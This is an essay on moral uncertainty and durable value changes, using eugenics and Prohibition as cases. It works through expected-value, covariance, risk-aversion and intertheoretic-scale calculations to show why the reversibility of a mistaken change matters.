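# Lasting value changes under moral uncertainty: the cost of being wrong and the worth of being able to reverse

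## What durable value changes are and how they can be morally mistaken

A value change is a lasting shift in the norms or moral priorities that guide a society or its institutions. Examples include the abolition of slavery and the rise of eugenics, a programme aimed at improving human populations through selective breeding. Because a norm can outlive the people who campaigned for it by centuries, such changes interest philosophers who work on longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally. Deciding whether to pursue such a change also resembles a problem that economists have long studied, which is when to take an irreversible step.

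Eugenics is a useful case because its supporters were so sure that it was an improvement. Francis Galton, the English statistician who coined the word, argued for it before the Sociological Society in London in May 1904. In *Eugenics*, Galton (1904) wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share of the next generation. He thought the idea should first be accepted as an academic question, then as a practical one, and finally enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He considered improving the stock a duty and a noble work, but warned that hasty action would discredit the science.

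By the 1920s the eugenics movement had popular, elite and government support in Germany, the United States, Britain, Mexico and elsewhere, according to *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. By the 1970s, officials had sterilised at least 60,000 people against their will under the laws of 30 American states. Nazi Germany sterilised at least 400,000. The institute now calls the theory scientifically erroneous and immoral. Spencer reported in *Remember When The U.S. Sterilized Black People?* that the American Society of Human Genetics has apologised for its part in the movement.

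The sterilisation laws ended. But if Galton's followers had found a way to make their new religion permanent, they would have had every reason, by their own values, to use it, just as an abolitionist would have had every reason to make abolition permanent. Should being hard to undo count against a change, and if so, by how much?

### Significance, persistence and contingency

An answer needs some way of saying how much a lasting change matters. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, break the value of a change into three factors. They start with some feature of the world and an event that affects it. Call the total value that the feature contributes, given the event, V, and the time for which the feature is present T. Then ΔV and ΔT are the differences that the event makes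 to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The definitions are:

Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

Significance is the average value per unit of time over the extra time that the event brings about. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration that would not have come about without the event: 1 if the feature depends on it entirely, 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts. When the three are multiplied together the durations cancel, which leaves the change in value:

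ΔV = Significance × Persistence × Contingency

Their worked example has four periods, and the value that the feature can contribute doubles each time.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. Two of the four are due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. Those two periods, the first and the last, contribute 1 and 8, so significance is their average, 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as the sum of the contributions from periods 1 and 4.

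Awkwardly, significance defined this way depends on what would have happened anyway, and in the example it matches neither the average value per period without the event (3) nor the average with it (15/4). MacAskill and colleagues therefore sketch a second version, in which significance is the average value given the event, V/T, and contingency is the share of value that the event accounts for, ΔV/V. With the same numbers, this gives 15/4 × 4 × 9/15, which is again 9. The two versions agree on each factor whenever the feature is worth a constant amount per unit of time and the event does not change that amount.

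The formula also applies to harmful features. The three philosophers allow any source of value or disvalue, even a particular headache, and a harmful feature has negative significance. Long persistence and high contingency make that significance more negative. Eugenic legislation was quite persistent and contingent. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and Swedish law allowed sterilisation without the patient's consent for forty years, from 1935 until 1975, while a British bill of 1931 failed, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. The British failure is some evidence of contingency, since similar ideas circulated in all three countries but did not lead to the same law everywhere.

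### Moral mistakes and factual ones

Galton's programme rested partly on false factual beliefs: that the population was degenerating, and that ability and pauperism were inherited. In *The problem with reproductive freedom*, Cavaliere (2019) describes another kind of failure, drawing on an "autopsy" of eugenics by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and colleagues. Eugenic programmes burdened poor people, disabled people, immigrants and ethnic minorities, while the benefits were meant for the educated and well-off.

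One way to tell moral mistakes from factual ones is to assume that the believers had their facts right. If heredity had worked exactly as the eugenicists supposed, forcing sterilisation on the "unfit" would still have treated some people as worth less than others. Any wrong that remains under that assumption is a moral mistake, which comes from wrong values rather than wrong predictions.

In practice, factual and moral mistakes are hard to separate. Cavaliere describes how beliefs about people's economic worth became beliefs about their moral worth, supported by bad biology. Galton proposed to leave morals out of eugenics as far as possible, arguing that everyone agrees it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. Two of the doctors who replied to him in 1904, Maudsley and Mercier, objected mainly that nobody could predict a child's character from its parents. Better genetics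 might have answered that objection, but it would not have settled the moral question. Philosophers still disagree about where the moral error lay. Some think genetic improvement is an acceptable aim that governments pursued by wrongful means, while others think the aim itself is misguided.

A moral sign error means judging that a change makes things better when it makes them worse, or the reverse. Misjudging the size of an improvement is a less serious error. If someone values a reform at 10 units a year and its true worth is 4, they may favour it over better projects, but the reform still does good. If its true worth is −10, the reform does harm for as long as it lasts, and more harm the better it succeeds.

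Calling a value change wrong requires a standard. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* briefly defines moral realism as the view that there are objective moral facts. For a realist, a sign error (taking something bad to be good, or the reverse) is a false belief about those facts. People who doubt that such facts exist often judge values by what a person or society would value after full and well-informed reflection. On that view, a eugenicist was mistaken if he would have given up his opinion after learning the biology, listening to the people the state had sterilised, and thinking it through.

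The second standard is hard to apply to value changes. If a change goes deep enough, people who grow up under it may reflect as carefully as their grandparents would have and still reach different conclusions. The change has then altered the standard as well as the values being judged, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts. Calculations about moral error don't require an answer, provided the standard stays fixed and present opinion can fall short of it. Only someone who holds that a society's current values are right by definition would have to reject the idea of a sign error.

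### Choosing when the values are in doubt

Nobody considering a value change knows for certain that it is a change for the better. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly what effects the tax would have. It would make people now alive poorer and, by slowing climate change, leave later generations better off. They still face moral uncertainty about whether to introduce it, which more climate science will not remove, because they do not know how much the interests of future people weigh against those of present people.

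The usual tool for decisions under uncertainty is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the closely related idea of expected utility with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which. If a full cure scores +100, death −100 and the partial cure +90, drugs B and C each have an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

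Jill's doubt is about medicine. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue for treating moral doubt in much the same way, with degrees of belief in rival moral views replacing the probabilities about drugs, at least where those views measure value in comparable terms. Other philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about the principles. Their position would make moral caution about permanent changes hard to justify, since the true principles would settle whether to make them. It also offers little help to people who must decide without knowing which principles are true, including anyone who proposes to change a society's values permanently.

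### Lock-in and reversibility

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a definition of "lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on likelihood, although in ordinary speech the term suggests a state that nobody can leave. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still at all probable. Values are locked in, for example, if powerful actors might once have come to adopt many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller set, which they are very unlikely to leave.

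MacAskill still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. Its everyday sense excludes rulers who could change their minds but never will, and he counts these among the central cases. Its technical sense is vague because nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable". A locked-in society could also keep changing, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The worked examples use the most extreme form of lock-in, a change that cannot be undone at all.

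Reversibility comes in degrees. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. In their example, dyeing a white cloth black is easy, but making it white again takes far more work. If returning costs 2 units, reversibility is 1/2; if it costs 100, reversibility is 1/100. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. The direct cost of returning a developed stretch of Sequoia National Park to wilderness includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost from displaced businesses.

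This measure suits a decision-maker who can deliberately reverse a change, but values can also drift back without anyone's effort. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2023), separates effects that fade by default once people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody must actively undo. His example is a campaign that brings an issue to politicians' attention and later looks like a mistake. The issue may slip down the agenda by itself, or the campaigners may go back to the people they persuaded and explain why they have changed their minds. Aird expects fading to matter more as a rule, but that is a guess about political attention and may not apply well to values that schools, courts and churches sustain. He also notes that the issue might have risen up the agenda anyway, only later. In that case, the campaign's effect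 shrinks even though the issue stays prominent, which is low contingency in the three-factor formula.

Correctability is the extent to which a value change that proves mistaken would in fact be undone, whether by fading or by deliberate reversal. It can be low even when the change would be easy to reverse. A parliament can repeal a law quickly, for example, but by then its members may hold the values the law expresses and see no reason to repeal it. Reversing a norm also does not undo its past effects. Sweden's change to its sterilisation law in 1975 did not restore the fertility of people already sterilised under it.

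### A standard example

As a simple example, a society is considering a value change that would last 1,000 years. The change would add 10 units of value a year if it is right and subtract 10 a year if it is wrong. The people deciding think it is 70% likely to be right. Without the change, the value at stake is zero throughout.

Over the whole period, the change is worth +10,000 units if right and −10,000 if wrong. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 = 4,000 units. In the formula, persistence is 1,000 years, contingency is 1 because none of this would happen otherwise, and significance is an expected 4 units a year. Multiplying the averages gives the correct result here only because the change lasts equally long whether it is right or wrong.

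The figures and the symmetry between gain and loss are stipulated. The doubt is purely moral because everyone agrees on what the change would do and disagrees only on whether that is good. Three further assumptions matter more.

There is no time discounting, so a unit of value in year 1,000 counts as much as a unit in year 1. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the expected value would fall from 4,000 to about 400. Roughly 95% of that would come from the first three centuries, so whether a change was permanent would matter little.

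The people deciding are also risk-neutral, so they regard this gamble as exactly as good as a certain 4,000 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory does not strictly require risk neutrality, and a risk-averse society could value the change less simply because it might go badly. With risk neutrality, any penalty for permanence must have a reason other than a dislike of gambling.

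The last assumption is the most contestable. It puts gains and losses on one scale, so that a unit gained if one moral view is true is as large as a unit lost if a rival view is true. Two views that agree about the value of welfare and differ only over whether beauty also matters can plausibly share a scale, with welfare as the common unit. It is much less clear how a utilitarian's count of lives saved could share a scale with an absolute prohibition on killing. Where views share no scale, the 4,000 is meaningless, and so is any discount taken from it.

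## How duration multiplies the cost of a moral error

The 4,000 units in the standard example are an expected gain of 7,000 (a 70% chance of +10,000) less an expected loss of 3,000 (a 30% chance of −10,000). Extending the change from 1,000 years to 2,000 would double both the loss from a moral error and the gain from a correct judgement. The expected gain would then be 14,000 and the expected loss 6,000, leaving 8,000. A risk-neutral judge who favours the change at 1,000 years should therefore favour it more strongly at 2,000.

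In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord reaches the same proportionality using a graph of humanity's value at each moment, where the area under the curve is total value. An action that raises the whole curve by a fixed amount adds that amount times humanity's remaining duration, and an action that lowers it by a fixed amount subtracts the corresponding product.

*Cultural persistence*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual inference that the more persistent a positive change in people's moral views is, the more valuable causing it may be. This is true of changes that are in fact positive, but people deciding whether to make a change can only estimate how likely it is to be positive. The inference is therefore not a general argument for making changes last when they seem good.

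### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the change is right, G the total gain if it is right and L the total loss if it is wrong. The change has positive expected value when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

The left side is the odds of being right. Break-even confidence, the probability at which the change is worth zero, is L / (G + L). In the standard example, gain and loss are equal, so break-even confidence is 50%, and 70% is well above it.

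To see where duration comes in, split each total into a yearly amount and a number of years. If the change is right, it adds g a year for T(right) years. If it is wrong, it subtracts l a year for T(wrong) years. The rule becomes

p / (1 − p) > (l / g) × (T(wrong) / T(right))

When a mistake would last as long as a success, the durations cancel, and break-even confidence is 50% whether the change lasts one year or a million. Someone only 40% confident should refuse either change, but has far more to lose from the million-year one. Duration affects the verdict through the ratio of how long a mistake would last to how long a success would.

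### When mistakes end sooner

Suppose that society would recognise a mistaken change and reverse it after 50 years, but would keep a good one for the full 1,000. The expected gain is still 7,000, but the expected loss falls from 3,000 to 0.3 × 10 × 50 = 150, so the change is worth 6,850. Break-even confidence drops from 50% to a little under 5%, so even people who thought the change was probably wrong could reasonably try it. The calculation assumes that switching back causes no loss of its own and that the 50 bad years do no lasting damage, which would not be true of a sterilisation law.

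Multiplying averages gives a very different answer. Let S be the value per year and T the number of years. The average of S is 4. The average of T is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 50 = 715. Their product is 2,860, less than half the true value. The missing part is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

E[S × T] = E[S] × E[T] + Cov(S, T)

E stands for the expected value, or average. The covariance is the average product of S's and T's distances from their own averages. If the change is right, S is 6 above its average and T is 285 above, so the product is 1,710. If the change is wrong, S is 14 below and T is 665 below, so the product is 9,310. Weighting these products by their probabilities gives a covariance of 0.7 × 1,710 + 0.3 × 9,310 = 3,990. Adding 2,860 gives 6,850.

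Under lock-in, the covariance is zero, because a change that nobody can undo lasts 1,000 years whether it is right or wrong. The permanent change is expected to last 285 years longer than the correctable one but is worth 2,850 units less, because the extra years are all spent under a mistake and each one subtracts 10 units.

| Who or what ends the change | Years if right | Years if wrong | Product of averages | Covariance | Expected value | Break-even confidence |
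|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is permanent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Society reverses only mistakes | 1,000 | 50 | 2,860 | +3,990 | 6,850 | 5% |
| It ends after 50 years regardless | 50 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| Society reverses only good changes | 50 | 1,000 | 1,340 | −3,990 | −2,650 | 95% |

The last row is extreme, but societies do sometimes undo good changes, and the covariance is negative wherever they reverse them more readily than bad ones.

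Scoring significance and persistence separately can therefore put projects in the wrong order. Suppose a foundation compares the permanent version with the one that society would reverse if mistaken. Both score 4 for significance, but the permanent version scores 1,000 for persistence and the correctable one 715. Multiplying the scores puts the permanent version ahead by 4,000 to 2,860, when the correctable version is actually worth more, by 6,850 to 4,000. The correctable version scores lower on persistence because its failures would be short-lived, even though this is its main advantage.

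MacAskill and colleagues warn against this when they set out their three-factor formula, because the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. They suggest either working out the change in value for each possible outcome first and then taking the average, or redefining significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, which they think will often be more convenient. For the correctable version, significance under the second method is 6,850 / 715, or about 9.6 units a year. It is close to 10 because 700 of the 715 expected years are good and only 15 are bad.

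The second method gives the right total, but it makes significance harder to estimate. If a panel of moral philosophers were asked how good the new value is likely to be, they would answer 4. To reach 9.6, they would also need to know how long mistakes last, which is a question for historians and political scientists.

The same error can also have the opposite effect. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how well things go if humanity survives. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. These values average 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world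 was badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is 1.9% of the best feasible. Multiplying the averages therefore overstates the value of their work about fivefold.

### Good changes that would have happened anyway

Whether a change would have happened anyway can depend on whether it is right, just as its persistence can. Ord notes that a scientific discovery seems to make every later year better, but somebody else would usually have made it soon after, so the benefit is temporary. He considers this a serious challenge to many proposed improvements, though a weaker one when values are about to become locked in.

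In the standard example, suppose society would have adopted the change without help after 200 years if it is right, but never if it is wrong. Acting now then gains 200 good years or causes 1,000 bad ones. The expected value is 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 = −1,600, and break-even confidence rises to 83%. If society would reverse a mistake after 50 years, the expected value is 1,400 − 150 = 1,250, and the change is again worth making.

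People who are optimistic about moral progress have less reason to make their own values permanent, since the good ones would probably have arrived anyway. This argument doesn't work for pessimists, who think good values may never come unless somebody establishes them now.

### Fading that ignores right and wrong

Values can also end for reasons unrelated to their merits, such as a conquest or a change of technology. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models such endings as exogenous nullifying events. In his model, someone intervenes to put the world into a better state, hoping it will stay there. A negative event can later take the world out of that state, or a positive event can put the world into it even without the intervention. After either one, the state of the world no longer depends on the intervention.

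If these events arrive at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). In Tarsney's simplest model, where the better state is worth a constant v a year, the intervention is worth

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the intervention raises the probability of the better state. The integral runs from the start to the end of the period and gives the expected number of years before the first nullifying event. At a rate of 1% a year, this is about 100 years. The standard example would then be worth 700 − 300 = 400 units, the same as at a discount rate of 1%, and Tarsney says that these events act like a discount rate. At 0.1% a year, the expected life is 632 years and the value is about 2,530 units. Break-even confidence is 50% in both cases, because nullifying events shorten good and bad changes alike.

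When the rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rates matter most for the distant future. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1%, the expected life over 1,000 years is about 550 years, whereas the average rate of 0.5% would give only about 200.

In this model, the effect of making a value change permanent depends on how values would otherwise fade. If they fade at 2% a year regardless of merit, they last about 50 years on average, and the standard example is worth 200 units. Permanence would raise that by 3,800 units, to 4,000. If only mistaken values fade at 2%, the example is worth 6,850 units, and permanence would lower that by 2,850, to 4,000. Whether real societies are closer to losing values at random or to correcting their mistakes is an empirical question.

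Tarsney suspects that the rate is higher for efforts to reform institutions or change social values than for efforts to prevent human extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. He counts this as a reason to favour preventing extinction. For someone unsure of their values, the possibility of undoing a reform may be an advantage if people use it selectively.

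He also points out that a state of affairs may persist without staying good, a possibility that the standard example assumes away. His case is a civilisation that survives for a very long time while wandering between good and bad institutions or moral norms. A norm might similarly suit the conditions of one age and harm the next, so a change that was right when it was introduced can do more harm than good if it becomes permanent. If a change adds 10 units of value a year for 200 years and subtracts 10 a year afterwards, it is worth +2,000 if it ends after 200 years and −6,000 if it lasts for 1,000.

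### Risk aversion

Risk aversion is a separate reason for caution about duration, even if good and bad changes last equally long. The good and bad outcomes are 20 units apart for a one-year change and 20,000 units apart for a 1,000-year change. Whether the wider spread can reverse the verdict depends on the kind of risk aversion.

One kind of risk aversion treats each extra unit of value as mattering slightly less than the one before. Consider a judge who is roughly indifferent to a coin toss that wins 10,000 units or loses 5,000, and whose utility from x units is 1 − e^(−x/10,000), a form economists often use. At 70% confidence, this judge would accept the change if it lasted 500 years and refuse it if it lasted 1,000, switching at about 850 years. This attitude is hard to justify. A second million dollars matters less to its owner than the first, but the units here already measure moral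 value. It would be strange to give less weight to the wellbeing of people born in the year 3000 because earlier centuries had plenty.

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, leaves the value of outcomes alone and changes their weights. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher who prefers a certain 49 new species to an even chance of 100 or none. A risk-averse person gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability, and the best outcome less. One simple version raises the probability of doing better than the worst outcome to a power k, where k is greater than 1. The standard example is then worth

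−10,000 + 0.7^k × 20,000

| k | Value if permanent | Break-even confidence if permanent | Value if society reverses mistakes after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 4,000 | 50% | 6,850 |
| 1.5 | about 1,700 | 63% | about 5,650 |
| 2 | −200 | 71% | 4,645 |

Doubling the duration of the permanent change doubles its value in each row but changes no signs. Under this theory, a risk-averse judge demands more confidence than a risk-neutral one, but the same amount for a change of ten years as for one of ten thousand. Being able to reverse mistakes is also worth more to the risk-averse judge, at 4,845 units when k = 2, compared with 2,850 for the risk-neutral judge.

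Pettigrew himself uses the theory to compare hastening human extinction with preventing it. He assumes that a long happy future is 100 times as likely as an equally long miserable one, and finds that moderate risk aversion still favors hastening extinction. The result depends on how small his probabilities are. He puts the happy future at one in 100,000, and with a probability that small, k = 1.5 gives a slight increase in the chance of the worst outcome over 300 times the weight of an equal increase in the chance of the best. He stays agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or reject the longtermist assumptions behind it.

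Pettigrew's best case for risk aversion concerns choices made on behalf of other people. A mountaineer leading a roped party of eight towards a dangerous section cannot consult them, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further and would use the most cautious reasonable attitude unless the affected person's own attitude is known. Lasting changes to a society's values seem to fit the argument well, since they affect generations whom nobody can ask.

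But those generations differ from the climbers, because present actions affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, an article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, raises this objection. A value change might itself make later generations more or less willing to take risks. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for people's risk attitudes gives no guidance where different people would exist under different outcomes. The *Monist* article adds that someone who fears future risks might do better to reduce them directly than to prevent the future from happening. Similarly, a cautious society could adopt a value change and keep the means of reversing it, rather than reject the change.

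A reformer's risk aversion may also be misdirected, as when she refuses a good gamble because she could not bear to be the person who entrenched a mistake. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish aversion to risk in the difference one makes from aversion to risk in how good the world is overall. They argue that the first conflicts with benevolence. It can lead people to choose an option even though another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. It can also defeat a group's shared aims. If 100 reformers each had an independent gamble like the standard example, taking all of them would almost certainly do more good than harm, yet each reformer might refuse her own. But moral errors are rarely independent. Reformers who share an outlook may all be wrong together, and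 then taking many gambles does not reduce the risk.

### Losses larger than gains

A risk-neutral judge can also be cautious, if a mistake would do more harm than a success would do good. Suppose that a wrong change does 30 units of harm a year and a right one still does 10 units of good. The expected value of the standard example is then 7,000 − 9,000 = −2,000, and break-even confidence is 75%. If the change lasts 2,000 years, the expected value falls to −4,000. But it would be negative even for a single year, so a longer duration only increases the expected loss.

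A longer duration can turn a good bet into a bad one only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. Suppose that a right change adds a steady 10 units a year, while a wrong one subtracts 5 a year in the first century, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and so on, perhaps because the group whose interests it ignores keeps growing. If we are 70% confident that the change is right, its expected value is 1,300 units if it lasts 400 years and −1,250 if it lasts 1,000.

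People who think that intense suffering outweighs comparable happiness, or that wronging people is worse than benefiting them is good, will generally expect larger losses than gains. Pettigrew's model instead assumes that the worst pain is exactly as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The gap between losses and gains depends partly on estimates of how bad moral errors tend to be. Anyone who has already raised the loss from 10 to 30 because they fear a permanent mistake should hesitate to apply a risk-averse rule as well, since that would count the same fear twice.

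## How likely and how bad a moral sign error is

The standard example assumes a 30% chance of being wrong and a loss of 10 units a year if so. Anyone applying the break-even rule to a real value change has to estimate both figures. History provides some evidence about the chance of error. The size of the loss is harder to estimate, because it depends on how one puts rival moral theories on a single scale.

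### The chance that a society is badly wrong

Most past societies did terrible things while thinking well of themselves, and Williams infers in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that modern Western societies probably do too. The Romans considered themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. This was progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume it was that lucky.

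His other argument is based on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of 15 independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, that the American rate of imprisonment is not one, and that world poverty is not one. The probability that all 15 are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%. This person should think it more likely than not that some moral catastrophe is happening, while remaining confident in each claim.

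The 46% depends on the claims being independent. If they all rested on one assumption, so that they were either all true or all false, the chance of any error would be only 5%. If at most one of them could be false, it would be 15 × 5% = 75%. Williams thinks his figures are conservative because a full list would be much longer, some items deserve more than a 5% chance of error, and many possible errors exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

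It is often unclear which choice is the cautious one, because a moral error can lie in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has permitted the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million of them a year is comparably bad. If fetuses don't matter morally, a culture that teaches women to carry accidental pregnancies to term may be derailing a million lives a year for no good reason. So a society that refuses every value change for fear of making a mistake may be continuing one it already makes.

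### What the historical record can support

Williams says he is not a historian and that his view of the past is largely an impression. His examples may be a biased sample, since people remember slavery and the Inquisition because they were so bad. But he also goes beyond famous cases, challenging readers to name one other society without systematic discrimination, needless wars or routine torture. Yet even if every society has made at least one grave error, we can infer little from that about what share of its moral beliefs were wrong. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because lists of past mistakes leave out the ones people still make.

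A more serious problem is that slavery, the subjection of women and judicial torture were mostly inherited practices. Where they ended, it was often because reformers changed what people valued. These practices are therefore better evidence against leaving values alone than against changing them. Someone considering a value change should compare it with other deliberate reforms whose supporters were sure they were right.

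Eugenics, which led to tens of thousands of forced sterilisations in the United States, belongs in that group. In 1927, twenty years after Indiana passed its first sterilisation law, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. Prohibition is another candidate. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, wrote a ban on alcohol into the US Constitution, and the country repealed it in 1933. Williams accuses Congress of hubris for binding later legislators, who would have seen the ban's effects. Prohibition is a weaker example of a moral sign error than eugenics, because much of the case for repeal was about crime and smuggling rather than whether drinking is wrong.

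Two failures are not enough to estimate how often confident moral reforms go wrong. Abolitionists and suffragists were just as sure of themselves, and they were right. Estimating the rate would require a list of all such reforms, including the forgotten ones, and a judge with sound values to decide which were mistakes.

The sterilisation laws are more useful as evidence about how well scrutiny works. Suppose that half of all proposed value changes are good, and that 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones win approval in public debate. An approved change then has a 70% chance of being right, as in the standard example. But if legislators, scientists and judges share the same prejudices, 60% of the bad changes might win approval. The chance that an approved change is right then falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%, and the value of the standard example falls from 4,000 units to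 about 770.

### One change or a whole set of values

A careful reformer could accept Williams's second argument and remain just as confident in her own proposal. Someone who is 46% confident that all 15 claims are right is still 95% confident in each. The argument shows that a society is probably wrong about something, but it gives no reason to suspect one well-examined change in particular. The historical argument does give her some reason for doubt, since the supporters of sterilisation also believed they had examined their proposal well.

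The 46% matters more if somebody wants to make a whole set of values permanent at once, as the founders of a state or a religion might. Even then, much depends on how errors combine. Suppose that each of 15 values adds 10 units a year if right and subtracts 10 if wrong. If the results simply add up, the set has an expected value of 15 × (9.5 − 0.5) = 135 units a year, and making it permanent looks very worthwhile. But suppose a single error makes the whole set harmful, so that it is worth +10 a year with no errors and −10 with any. Its expected value is then about −0.7 units a year. A society that treated everyone justly except for a large enslaved class would be closer to this second case.

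### How large the loss is

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use an example to show why a moral loss is hard to measure. Harry is choosing between chicken, which he would enjoy more, and a vegetarian meal. He is unsure whether to believe "ordinary morality", which in their simplified version gives a unit of human welfare 10,000 times the weight of a unit of animal welfare, or a view that gives the two equal weight. One could turn ordinary morality into the equality view either by raising the value of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the value of human welfare to the animal level.

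| | Ordinary morality | Equality, raising animals | Equality, lowering humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Eat nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure under "raising animals" is 10,000 times the corresponding figure under "lowering humans", so the two versions of equality rank the meals in the same way. Someone certain of equality wouldn't need to know which version she held, but Harry does because he is unsure whether equality or ordinary morality is right. If ordinary morality is right, chicken is better than the vegetarian meal by 89 units. If equality is right, chicken is worse by 9,910 units under "raising animals" and by 0.991 under "lowering humans". Using L / (G + L), his break-even confidence in ordinary morality is 99.1% if he raises animals and 1.1% if he lowers humans.

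The same figures could represent the yearly value of a norm that permits eating chicken, compared with one that forbids it. If a society is 70% confident in ordinary morality, making the permissive norm last 1,000 years is worth about −2.9 million units on one scale and +62,000 on the other. The 10-unit loss in the standard example also depends on a choice of scale, which the example leaves unstated.

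MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that both ways of setting the scale are permissible and that a person may have some confidence in each. But the larger scale tends to dominate any mixture of the two. Suppose Harry thinks that, if equality is true, there is a 1% chance that the raised version is correct. His average loss is then about 100 units and his break-even confidence is 53%. If he thinks the chance is 50%, his break-even confidence is 98%. The three philosophers find it somewhat plausible that the version with higher stakes should mostly decide the matter, but they worry about "fanaticism" if confidence in that version is very small.

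Ted Lockhart, an early writer on moral uncertainty, suggested treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. For Harry, that makes the loss 99 units and break-even confidence about 53%. But if Harry can no longer choose to eat nothing, ordinary morality's gap shrinks from 99 units to 89 and break-even confidence falls to 50%, even though the moral case for and against eating chicken hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who follows this rule can make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously.

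### Why hard-to-reverse changes tend to be more uncertain

People are likely to be most uncertain about the decisions whose mistakes would last longest. Schubert and Garfinkel explain why in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, using a social movement's strategic choices as an example. A movement that has taken a hard-to-reverse step usually doesn't face that decision again. The hard-to-reverse options it has left are therefore mostly ones it has never tried, which people tend to know less about.

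In the standard example, if inexperience lowered confidence that the change is right from 70% to 60%, the expected value would halve to 2,000 units. For a risk-neutral judge, the expected value would not necessarily fall if the extra doubt were only about how much good a right change would do or how much harm a wrong one would do.

Schubert and Garfinkel allow for cases where other people have already made the same choice. Someone considering an academic career can look at how other academics have fared. Societies can learn from each other's norms in the same way, though this doesn't guarantee good judgement. Many American states, for example, could observe Indiana's sterilisation law and passed their own.

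They also discuss the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any single member of a group can make a decision for everyone. Suppose ten movements independently judge the same value change, and each has a 70% chance of approving it if it is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. If any one of them can make the change alone, a bad change has a 97% chance of happening, compared with nearly 100% for a good one. Someone who initially thought the change equally likely to be good or bad, and then learned only that it had happened, should be about 51% confident that it was good. Few movements can change a whole society's values without help, so this calculation applies mainly to small groups with unusual power.

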